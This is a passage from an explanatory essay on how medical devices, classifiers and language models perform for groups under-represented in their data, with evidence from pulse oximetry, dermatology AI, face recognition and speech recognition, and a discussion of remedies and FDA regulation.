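Some of that error may come from the records. About 30% of people had no smoking status, and Au and colleagues counted them as non-smokers, which would lower the predictions, probably most for groups that smoke more. Their table shows that 70% of Asian adults and 76% of White adults had no blood-sugar result, which contradicts their suggestion that the full version behaved differently across groups because Asian adults were missing more blood and urine tests. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025), another evaluation, found the greatest overestimate among Chinese patients and almost none among Asian Indians.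 Predictions for Chinese adults have therefore been too high in three separate populations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and compares how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. It then converts that ratio, R, into an oxygen level with a curve that manufacturers fit to volunteers who breathe thin air while researchers sample their blood. A common textbook approximation is:

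oxygen saturation = 110 − 25R

The device contains a prediction equation, as a body-fat scale does. If skin pigment lowers the measured ratio by 0.06, the reading is 1.5 points too high.

Oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so a patient who needs oxygen can look well. Albert and Delano's 2021 paper incorrectly says that the devices underestimate it.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within minutes of them. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which usually reassure doctors, the blood sample showed a true oxygen level below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. In a second set of intensive-care patients from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

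Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found a smaller relative gap among 1,216 patients with COVID-19. At least one such hidden low occurred in 28.5% of Black patients, 29.8% of Hispanic patients, 30.2% of Asian patients and 17.2% of White patients. The figure for Asian patients could easily be off by ten percentage points because there were only 63 of them.

Both studies classified patients by recorded race, a crude stand-in for skin colour, and hospitals take blood samples mainly from very ill people. Shi and colleagues (2022) pooled 32 studies and found that oximeters read on average about 1.1 points too high in people with dark skin and 1.5 points too high in people described as Black. Even with average errors this small, many readings can be dangerously wrong, because individual readings vary by several points around the average and a small shift pushes more of them across a treatment threshold.

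The old pulse oximeter tests included some people with dark skin. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in 2013 asked for at least ten volunteers, including two with dark skin, or 15% if that was more. If the typical error is 2 points for everyone, and the device also reads 3 points too high for those two people, the typical error for the whole group of ten rises only from 2 to about 2.4 points, so the problem would be hard to see in a pooled accuracy figure.

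### Darker skin, younger patients and other languages

Image classifiers have a more obvious difficulty with skin colour. The usual explanation, as Keeling notes, is that darker skin is scarce in the training data. To test this, Groh and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 114 skin conditions using images of some skin types, then tried it on the others. It was most accurate on skin types close to those it had trained on.

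Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three existing classifiers on 656 images of lesions that doctors had biopsied. They matched the patients with the lightest and darkest skin by diagnosis, age and sex. The AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions was:

| Classifier | Lightest skin (types I and II) | Darkest skin (types V and VI) |
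|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On the darkest skin, one classifier did no better than chance and the other two did only slightly better. All three also did far worse on light skin than their developers had reported, so accuracy dropped a lot for everyone on a new hospital's photographs, and dropped further for darker skin. The 2025 test on Colombian patients also found substantial differences by skin type.

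Children are the clearest case of a group whose anatomy changes how an image should be read. The chest X-ray training set in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* has 66,760 entries, none from patients under 18, while two of its outside test sets include nearly 2,000 children's entries each. Shin and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial program approved for adults on 2,273 children's X-rays. It caught 67% of the abnormal ones and correctly classified 87.5% of all the X-rays. When they excluded children aged two or under and the program's judgements about enlarged hearts, those figures rose to 86% and 97%.

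A heart wider than half the chest suggests disease in an adult but is often normal in a baby. A model that learned the adult rule will flag healthy infants, and training it on more adults won't fix this. The adult program worked well for older children, which a doctor could not have learned from the label "not tested on children".

Language models fail for a different reason, which is that words from scarce languages rarely appear in their training text. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan et al., 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages. The models did well in languages with plenty of training text and much worse in scarce ones, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Translation errors may account for part of this. The models are also more than a year old, so the gaps in current ones are probably smaller. Models would presumably do even worse in a language absent from their training text,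 since the languages tested were only scarce.

### What predicts a failure

A group's absence from the development data is, by itself, a weak predictor of whether a system does worse for that group. Alloula and colleagues tested whether a group gained more from being in the retraining data if it had been rare in the original data, if the original model did badly on it, or if the disease was unusually common or rare in it. None of these factors consistently explained the gains. For example, patients with medical devices such as tubes or pacemakers made up less than a fifth of the original X-ray data, but adding more of them brought no improvement.

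A better explanation is that the link between inputs and outcome differs between groups. This accounts for the babies' hearts, the light passing through darker skin and the lower rate of heart disease among Chinese adults with a given set of risk factors. These cases also suggest that the kind of failure depends on how the link differs. A shift in average risk makes predicted risks too high or too low but leaves the ranking mostly intact, which is why recalibration fixed the Framingham equations. The ranking fails as well when the same picture is a sign of health in one group and disease in another.

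That link often changes when an input is a proxy for something else. A chest drain stands in for a collapsed lung only in patients whom doctors have already treated, and the sex setting on a body-fat scale stands in for hormones only in people whose hormones match it. The 2013 heart-risk equations used the same "White" version for South Asian and East Asian patients, although its errors for the two groups ran in opposite directions. The most useful check without any data is probably to ask what each input stands for and whether it still does so in the new group.

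Plausible explanations are not a reliable way to predict which groups a system will do worse for. Breast tissue was a sensible explanation for worse X-ray results in women, but it turned out to be wrong. Few people would have guessed that models trained on women would do poorly on men's kidneys in one dataset and not in another. The explanations that fit best also tend to come after the test, when it is easy to find a reason for a result.

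Alloula and colleagues offer something more exact. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its decision. They measure how far apart two groups are in those numbers among people with the same diagnosis, using the total variation distance, ε. It is 0 if the two groups look identical to the model and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For two models that share this step and differ only in the mix of groups used to train the last layer, they prove that:

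|A₁(g) − A₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|

A₁ and A₂ are the overall accuracies of the two models, and A₁(g) and A₂(g) are their accuracies for group g. If the overall accuracies are equal and ε is 0.02, leaving out the group can change its accuracy by at most four percentage points. If ε is 0.17, the limit is 34 points, too loose to be much use. In the experiments, though, larger distances also went with larger actual effects. Groups defined by the type of image, such as the angle of an X-ray, were generally further apart than groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity, and leaving them out reduced their accuracy more.

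Čevora and colleagues found that moving to a different dataset lowered their overlap score by 5% to 11%, while a change of age or sex lowered it by 1% to 6%. A hospital that checks only for demographic gaps could therefore miss a larger one caused by its scanner.

For a group that is truly missing, the distance has the same drawback as most of the methods for estimating accuracy without data. Calculating it requires images from members of the group and their correct diagnoses, and a hospital that has both can test the system on those images instead.

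## Whether adding the missing people fixes the problem

When a test shows that a system works badly for a group missing from its data, collecting data from the group and retraining the system helps most if the problem was too few examples of the group. It helps little if the inputs leave out something that matters for the group, and it can reinforce the error if the group's labels are wrong.

### The first hundred people and the next thousand

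Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as the sum of three parts:

error for G ≈ σ²/n_G^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_G is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. σ² and τ² set how much error each kind of data can remove, and p and q set how quickly more data removes it. δ is the error that remains no matter how much data is added.

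The first two terms differ because groups share only part of what a model has to learn. Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear equation in which two groups have the same coefficients except for one constant, like the sex term in a body-fat equation. Data from both groups help to estimate the shared coefficients, but only data from G help to estimate G's constant, so the error from that estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n_G.

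Suppose a system trained on 10,000 people from other groups is wrong for 30% of G. Take σ² = 1, τ² = 2, p = q = 0.5 and a floor of 5%:

| Members of G added | Own-group term | Shared term | Floor | Error for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 30% (measured) |
| 100 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 5% | 17.0% |
| 1,100 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5% | 9.9% |
| 11,100 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5% | 7.3% |

Adding the first 100 people reduces error by 13 points and adding the next 1,000 reduces it by 7, so each of the first 100 reduces error about 18 times as much, on average, as each of the next 1,000. Adding another 10,000 reduces it by less than 3 points in total.

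The 30% in the first row is an assumption, because the formula doesn't work when nobody from the group is in the data: its first term grows without limit as n_G approaches zero. Rolf and colleagues apply the formula only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 in their experiments. The formula can't predict how much adding the first few members of a missing group will help.

They fitted the formula to five datasets, and the results differed a lot. By their estimates, doubling a group's examples would cut the own-group term by about 28% for pictures of animals, 13% for skin lesions in patients aged 55 or over, and only 1% for women in census data on income. They caution against taking the individual values literally, because quite different values can fit the same results.

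More data can also make a model perform worse. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-lesion model on images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 images, and all of its images were benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

The formula implies that developers should recruit small groups at more than their share of the population, even if they care only about average accuracy. For example, if all groups are equally hard to learn about, if p is 0.5, and if G makes up 2% of the population, average error is lowest when about 7% of the training set comes from G. This is because an extra member of G reduces G's error much more than an extra member of a large group reduces that group's error, which outweighs G's small share of the average.

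Working out the right number for a real system is harder. Rolf and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted a book review's star rating from its text, using a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books. They used the fitted formula to choose the mix of a larger sample that would minimise error for whichever genre did worse. On average this beat both an even split and the population's mix. But over ten runs, the recommended share for one genre in a sample of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%, so a pilot of this size is a poor guide to how many people to recruit.

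Developers also have to keep some recruits for testing, or the new system's accuracy for G will still be unknown. With only 100 people, the usual compromise is to train five times, leaving out a different 20 each time and testing on those 20. Every recruit's data is then used for both training and testing, but never for both with the same model.

### Too little data, too simple a model, or a missing measurement

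Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts, each with its own remedy:

error for G = variance + bias + noise

More data reduces variance, the error that comes from having a small training sample and would change if the developer drew a different one. A more flexible model reduces bias, which in this statistical sense is the error of a model too simple to fit the group, such as a straight line through a curved relationship. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the inputs it has, such as the error from hormones in a body-fat equation that doesn't include them. Extra participants can't reduce noise, but a new input might.

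A developer can partly separate error caused by too little data from error caused by the model or the inputs by training on larger and larger portions of the data and plotting the group's error each time. If the error is still falling at the end, more data should help. If it has levelled off, the problem is the model or the inputs. Chen and colleagues say these two causes are hard to distinguish when there are many inputs. The method requires some data on the group.

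Chen and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts from American census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 39% of the men who earned that much and 45% of the women. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between these two rates fell by 40%. The researchers estimated that a gap of 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

The gap in false alarms, by contrast, would hardly shrink if more of the same records were collected. Among people without a high income, the model wrongly predicted one for 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women, a gap of about 8 points. The estimated gap with unlimited data was also about 8 points.

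Chen and colleagues then looked for where a new measurement might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. One possible reason is that "manager" covers a wide range of jobs and the other inputs explain men's pay better than women's. If so, more specific job titles would help more than data on another 10,000 people.

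A group's share of the data was a poor guide to accuracy for that group in a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model had its lowest error on Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%.

Alloula and colleagues got a similar result when they adapted two large chest X-ray models, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the new training data by gender or race had little effect. Balancing it by procedure or by the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy within those groups by two or three points. They kept the total number of images fixed, so each extra image from one group replaced an image from another. Adding people to the existing data might do more. They also warn that others could misuse their findings as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

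### Face analysis, before and after an audit

Few systems have been publicly tested, repaired and retested. The best-known case began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. It also found that 80% of the people in one standard set of test photographs had lighter skin, as did 86% in another. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first set, or 22 people out of 500.

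"Gender Shades" tested three gender classification products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++), on a more balanced set of faces. The set contained the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist graded each person's skin type. The products classified between 88% and 94% of all the faces correctly, but the results differed widely by skin type and gender. Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

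The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and covered a wide range of skin types. All the mistakes Microsoft's classifier made there were on darker-skinned women.

They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the test again in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions:

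| Product | Darker-skinned women misclassified, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men misclassified, 2017 | Darker-skinned women misclassified, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

Overall error fell by 6 to 8 points as well, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing general accuracy. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, did much worse on the same test. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that the first audit pushed the companies it named to act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too.

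It is less clear that the added data caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both implied that more diverse training data was responsible, but neither disclosed what it had added or what else it had changed. The test set was also small and consisted of well-lit portraits, and a company could have tuned its software to photographs of that kind.

IBM later built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr, without asking them whether they wanted to be in a face-recognition dataset. The test set for the products recorded only "male" and "female", judged from names, titles and appearance, so the products' accuracy for transgender and nonbinary people remained unknown even after the repair.

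### Where face recognition stands now

Recognising a particular person is a different task from guessing gender, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested it for many years. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises, by age, sex and race, how often systems fail to match two photographs of the same person and how often they wrongly match photographs of different people.

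According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, error rates in those tests have roughly halved every two years. By March 2026, the best system missed a true match between two police mugshots about once in 500 attempts, at a setting that allowed one false match in a million.

The rate of missed matches differs fairly little between groups, but the rate of false matches differs greatly. The best system as of March 2025 made a false match about once in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about once in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best systems, the false-match rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

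Some of that is probably measurement error. Narrow groups have few images, so their error rates are noisy, and dividing one noisy rate by another makes the noise worse. NIST also uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and countries differ in their cameras, lighting and record-keeping. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that in practice the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5. Even so, a ratio much closer to 23 than to 1 is hard to attribute to cameras alone, and Gender Shades had been public for seven years by then.

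Unbalanced training data partly explains the gaps in accuracy. Western systems have done better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian systems have done the reverse. But balance is hard to achieve, because groups can differ in ways that counting people doesn't reveal. One collection, BUPT-Balancedface, has equal numbers of images of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. NIST's repeated tests show that some companies have reduced their gaps between one version and the next, while other companies' gaps have grown.

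Results look more encouraging for age estimation, such as software that guesses whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest systems NIST tested in spring 2026.

Better training data also can't make up for a poor photograph. Police in the United States arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he hadn't committed after software matched him to a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. The Federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind by March 2026, mostly of Black people. More accurate software doesn't answer Hassein's objection that a group may not want the police to recognise its members at all.

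### Recording the missing voices

Speech recognition is a cleaner example, because the people whose data was missing volunteered it and most of them stand to gain. Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, strokes and other conditions can cause dysarthria, which makes speech slurred, quiet or uneven. Developers trained speech recognition systems almost entirely on people without it. In 2022, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign started the Speech Accessibility Project, with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to record people with speech disabilities and share the transcribed recordings with researchers.

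*Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson et al., 2024) describes the first release, which contained recordings of 211 people with Parkinson's disease. The team kept another 42 speakers aside for testing. A recogniser that got 3.4% of words wrong for typical speakers got 36.3% wrong for these 42. After further training on the new recordings, it got 23.7% wrong.

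Adding speech from about 200 people removed a third of the errors, but the recogniser still made errors seven times as often for this group as for typical speakers. A later competition suggests that much of the remaining gap could be closed. By 2025, the project had shared more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with a wider range of conditions, and the winning team got 8.11% of words wrong. The two results aren't directly comparable because the competition had different test speakers and the teams started from stronger recognisers, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the extra 300 people and how much from better models.

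The volunteers also had to use a website and read prompts aloud, or have somebody help them. People with the most severe speech disabilities are probably the least likely to take part, so good average accuracy for the project's speakers may not apply to them.

### Reweighting, synthetic data and abstention

Recruiting is slow and expensive, so developers often look for a substitute. The cheapest is to reweight the training data so that the few members of G count for more. A related method trains the model to minimise its error on whichever group it currently does worst on.

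Rolf and colleagues tested both methods. The second did better than weighting on their two image datasets. Weighting made little difference to predictions of income or online course completion, and it made predictions of book ratings worse. The benefits were largest when a group was very scarce, but smaller than the benefit of a well-mixed training set. Neither method can help a group with no members in the data.

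An image generator can produce pictures of a skin disease on dark skin even if a hospital has none. In *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, Sagers and colleagues (2023) found that generated images improved skin-disease classifiers when real images were scarce. The gains levelled off once generated images outnumbered real ones by about ten to one, and they were much smaller than the gains from adding real images. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may be narrower now.

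A harder problem is that the generator may lack information about the group. If its training images included the disease on dark skin, it can reproduce some of what they showed. If they didn't, it may just darken a picture of the disease on light skin, even though redness that is obvious on light skin can look purple or brown on dark skin. Artificial records can have the same problem. A scale maker could create records for 1,000 artificial trans men by taking women's measurements and adding 5 kg of lean tissue to each. An equation fitted to those records would reproduce the 5 kg assumption, and a test on more of them would show excellent accuracy even if the assumption were wrong.

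A third substitute is to let the system abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Average accuracy on the remaining cases usually rises, but the benefit may go to the people the system already served well. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 people in a large group and 60 of 100 in a small one:

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstaining | 90% | 60% | 87.3% |
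| Cases the model abstains on | 200 (80 of them errors) | 40 (10 of them errors) | 240 |
| Accuracy on the remaining cases | 97.5% | 50% | 94.2% |

When the model abstains on low-confidence answers, overall accuracy rises by 7 points while accuracy for the small group falls by 10. This happens when the model makes its mistakes with high confidence, as when photo classifiers labelled blond men as not blond. Abstaining then removes the small group's correct low-confidence answers and leaves its high-confidence errors.

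*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) found that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups across five image and text datasets. For some groups, more abstention meant lower accuracy. When the researchers first trained the models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention improved accuracy for all of them. That training requires labelled data from each group, so abstention, which was meant to help when such data is missing, works best when developers already have it.

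Abstention can also make a classifier look more accurate in an audit than it is. IBM reported that its updated gender classifier misclassified 3.5% of darker-skinned women on a replica of the Gender Shades test, while outside researchers measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only results with confidence above 99%. The original audit had found that IBM's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but started at about 75% for darker-skinned women, so a 99% cut-off would exclude a far larger share of darker-skinned women, the group the software classified least accurately.

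### Wrong labels and unequal lives

All of these repairs assume the recorded outcomes are correct. Rolf and colleagues point out that if annotators systematically misrepresent a group, choosing the training mix that maximises accuracy on those annotators' labels won't serve the group.

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of those in A but only 60 of those in B, who find it harder to get an appointment. A model that reproduces the doctors' records perfectly would be 100% accurate for both groups when tested against those records, but it would miss 10 sick people in A and 40 in B. Adding 10,000 more people from B, with records from the same clinics, would not fix this, because the model would still learn to miss 40% of the sick people in B.

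Pfohl and colleagues show that measured accuracy can mislead in the other direction too. Even with correct labels and plenty of data, the best possible model will usually be more accurate for some groups than for others, because people's circumstances differ. Imagine a test result that is either clear, in which case 5% of patients turn out to be ill, or unclear, in which case 40% do. These rates are the same in every group. The best available prediction is "healthy" each time, which is wrong for 5% of clear results and 40% of unclear ones. If 80% of group A have clear results, the error rate for A is:

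0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

If past illness and poor housing mean that only half of group B have clear results, the error rate for B is:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

An auditor would find a gap of more than ten points and might ask for more data on B. More data would not narrow the gap, because the model already makes the best use of the test for both groups. A developer under pressure to close the gap could make worse predictions for A, but that would not help anyone in B. Better housing and a better test for the patients with unclear results would help.

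Pfohl and colleagues therefore advise against treating equal accuracy as the definition of fairness. They analyse a different check, which is whether the outcome happened equally often in each group among people with the same risk score. In the example it did, since 40% of people with unclear results were ill in each group. If the data represent the population, the best possible model that uses group membership passes this check in every situation they consider, but its error rates usually still differ between groups.

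The check still compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it wouldn't reveal the 40 sick people in group B whom no doctor had diagnosed. Finding them would require testing a random sample of the group, including people who had never seen a doctor about the disease.

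## Who should have to show that a system works, and for whom

A company can usually sell a system without showing how accurate it is for every group of people who will use it. Members of a group left out of the development data can complain, sue or pay for a study, but they start without the accuracy figures that the company could have collected. Laws and professional standards can leave the group to show how well the system works for its members, or make the developer do part of that work.

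Under American employment law, someone who believes that a hiring test unfairly screens out a group must first show a difference in results, usually with statistics. Only then must the employer show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. If nobody recorded who belongs to the group, the case may fail at the first step. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Workers can still sue, but government investigators are less likely to gather the statistics for them.

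### Checklists that developers can ignore

Researchers have designed several documentation templates that can expose a missing group if developers fill them in honestly. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, lists questions for dataset creators, including whether the data is a sample from a larger set, whether it is representative and, if not, why not. Creators also name the subpopulations that the data identifies and describe how each is distributed. They could answer all of these questions accurately and still overlook a group they hadn't thought of.

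Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card on which developers state whether any relevant groups were absent from the evaluation data. Such an absence is almost the definition of algorithmic exclusion. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, people who compile a health dataset should describe who is missing from it, and developers who use the dataset should describe what that means for their product.

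TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for research papers about clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe how representative their data is, compare the people in the test with those in the development data, and give accuracy for key subgroups with a margin of uncertainty. The checklist covers only reporting, so researchers who test a model on 300 white men can meet it by stating that in their paper.

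Studies that measured compliance have found it poor. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fewer than one in five had a section on limitations, and evaluation sections were about as rare. Most cards described how the developer trained the model, which suggests that developers document what they did more readily than what they did not do. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers on medical prediction models built with machine learning against an earlier version of TRIPOD, available since 2015. The median paper reported 39% of the applicable items.

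These documents take a developer a few hours and don't keep any product off the market, so they are hard to object to. But a developer can meet their requirements in full with a disclaimer, and leaving an answer blank has no consequence unless a journal, customer or regulator requires an answer.

Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), nevertheless argued for relying on tools of this kind because she thought legislators were reluctant to act and companies knew far more about their systems than the public did. She proposed codes of conduct, impact statements written before a system is released, and legal protection for employees who reveal a problem. Whistleblowers could help if a company had tested its product on a group and hidden bad results, but they would have no results to reveal if the company had never tested it on that group.

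### Proving that a device resembles an older one

For most medical devices in the United States, the maker has to show that the new device is similar to a "predicate", an older one already on sale. This is called the 510(k) route. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, includes a sample side-by-side comparison of the two devices' intended uses, components, algorithms and performance.

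A gap in testing can pass from one device to the next when makers only have to show that a new device matches an earlier one. Suppose the FDA cleared heart monitor A years ago after a test on men. The maker of B then shows that B agrees with A in men, and the maker of C shows that C agrees with B in men. Each company has met its burden of proof, but nobody has tested any of the three on women. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but it also considers alternatives if the maker gives a good scientific reason.

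Under the 510(k) process, a maker who changes a cable or a display doesn't have to repeat a clinical trial, so improvements reach patients sooner and cost less. The process is riskiest when the original test was narrow. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists advice on choosing a predicate, and on when a 510(k) needs clinical data, as still in development.

Many body-fat scales are exempt from even this comparison. Federal regulations don't require 510(k) review for body-composition analysers if the maker doesn't intend them to diagnose or treat a medical condition. A company can therefore sell a scale for tracking fitness without sending the FDA evidence that it is accurate for anybody. The FDA also leaves most low-risk "general wellness" products alone, under a policy that it reissued on 6 January 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital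 Health Final Guidance Documents*.

The FDA doesn't review oximeters sold for sport or wellness before they go on sale, so two finger clips with identical parts can face very different requirements depending on what their makers say they are for. This sensibly saves effort on products that can do little harm, but it works less well if buyers use a wellness clip to decide whether to go to hospital.

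Hospitals that build AI models for their own patients are another difficult case. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. A hospital has one advantage over a company. It has records of the patients on whom it will use the model, so it can see who is missing from the development data.

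### The draft rules for pulse oximeters

In January 2025 the FDA proposed shifting to makers of pulse oximeters much more of the burden of showing that the devices work across skin tones. Under its 2013 guidance, two darker-skinned volunteers out of ten had been enough. Under the new draft, a maker would test 150 or more healthy adults, sorted into three groups by the colour of their foreheads on a ten-point scale. Each group would include at least a quarter of the participants, or 38 people in a study of 150, and would be at least 40% male and 40% female. Half of the darkest group would also have to measure as very dark on an instrument, so a maker couldn't fill the group with people near its lighter boundary.

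The maker would then have to show that the average error differs between groups by no more than 3.5 percentage points when true blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by no more than 1.5 points when it is higher.

The statistical rule matters as much as the number of volunteers. Researchers who compare two groups usually start by assuming no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. A small study rarely finds enough evidence, which favours the maker. The FDA's draft reverses the assumption by requiring the maker to produce enough evidence to rule out an unacceptable gap, so uncertainty counts against the device.

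Suppose people's average errors vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With two darker-skinned volunteers and eight others, the margin of error for the gap between them would be:

1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/2 + 1/8) ≈ 2.3 points

A device that read two points too high for the darker-skinned volunteers would show no statistically significant difference. With 38 people in each group, the margin falls to:

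1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/38 + 1/38) ≈ 0.7 points

To show that the gap is below 1.5 points, the maker would need to measure a gap of less than about 0.8.

Makers who succeed could print on the package that the device performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones. The FDA also plans to publish a list of these devices. For oximeters already on sale, it recommends that makers collect the same kind of evidence, and it intends to review the results within 30 days if the device hasn't changed much. All other oximeters would carry only a general warning that skin pigment may affect readings, so buyers would notice that the new label was missing only if they already knew about it.

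The new test also leaves people out. Volunteers must be healthy enough to breathe thin air safely, while many patients who depend on oximeters are seriously ill and may have poor circulation. The draft also excludes people with uneven skin tone on the finger or forehead, which would probably rule out some people with vitiligo. For children under 12, the draft recommends comparing readings with blood samples from children, because a sensor that fits an adult may not fit a baby.

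A larger study costs more, and its cost doesn't depend on how many devices the maker sells. A $1 million study would add $10 to the price of each device for a company that sold 100,000 and $500 for one that sold 2,000. Some small makers might give up. The draft would also mostly affect new devices, since older ones could stay on sale without the test. Hospitals might then keep old oximeters with known problems for longer because replacements cost more.

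These costs seem justified for oximeters, because doctors use them constantly and researchers have already found errors that put patients at risk. They would be harder to justify for a device with no evidence of a difference in accuracy between groups and no plausible reason to expect one.

None of this is in force. FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The agency's plans for fiscal year 2026 listed the oximeter guidance only as under construction. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it moved up to the second tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* says the agency will publish second-tier documents "as resources permit". Until the new guidance replaces it, the 2013 guidance, with its two darker-skinned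 volunteers, remains the official advice.

### The draft rules for AI-enabled devices

The FDA published a second draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on the same day in January 2025. It defines AI bias as a tendency to produce systematic errors, sometimes unforeseeable, that can affect all or part of the population a device is meant for. It recommends that makers use representative data for development, testing and monitoring, and evaluate performance across subgroups.

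Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* lists the subgroups that makers should generally analyse, including sex, gender, age, race, ethnicity, the hospital that supplied the data and the equipment that recorded it. Makers should also test on data from sites that did not supply the training data. If they followed this advice, the FDA's summaries would contain much of the information they now lack.

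The maker also chooses the intended use against which the FDA judges the data. A company with no data on children can say that its device is for adults, so the cheapest way to satisfy the recommendation is sometimes to narrow the label.

Two major trade associations objected that parts of the FDA's draft guidance repeated its existing advice (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*). The objection has some force, since duplicate paperwork costs money and doesn't bring more people into studies. But it doesn't justify dropping the recommendation to report results by subgroup, because few makers publish them.

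King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) notes that the FDA missed its September 2024 deadline for issuing the draft guidance. The agency put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, and Taylor reports that it became a top priority for fiscal 2027. In the autumn of 2026, a senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

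### Changes to federal data on gender and diversity

Since January 2025, the US government has stopped recording who belongs to some groups, which makes it harder to measure how accurate a system is for them. On 20 January, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which defines sex as male or female and fixed at conception. It requires federal forms that ask for a person's sex to offer only those two options and bars them from asking for gender identity.

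Agencies also changed data they had already collected. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (2025), Freilich and Kesselheim examined 232 government health datasets that agencies had modified in early 2025 and found substantial changes in 114. In 106 of those, the agency had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Most of the changes did not appear in the datasets' logs. A column that recorded how people described themselves can now look like a record of their sex at birth. Analysts already struggled to tell which of the two a "sex" field contained, and the changed headings make that harder.

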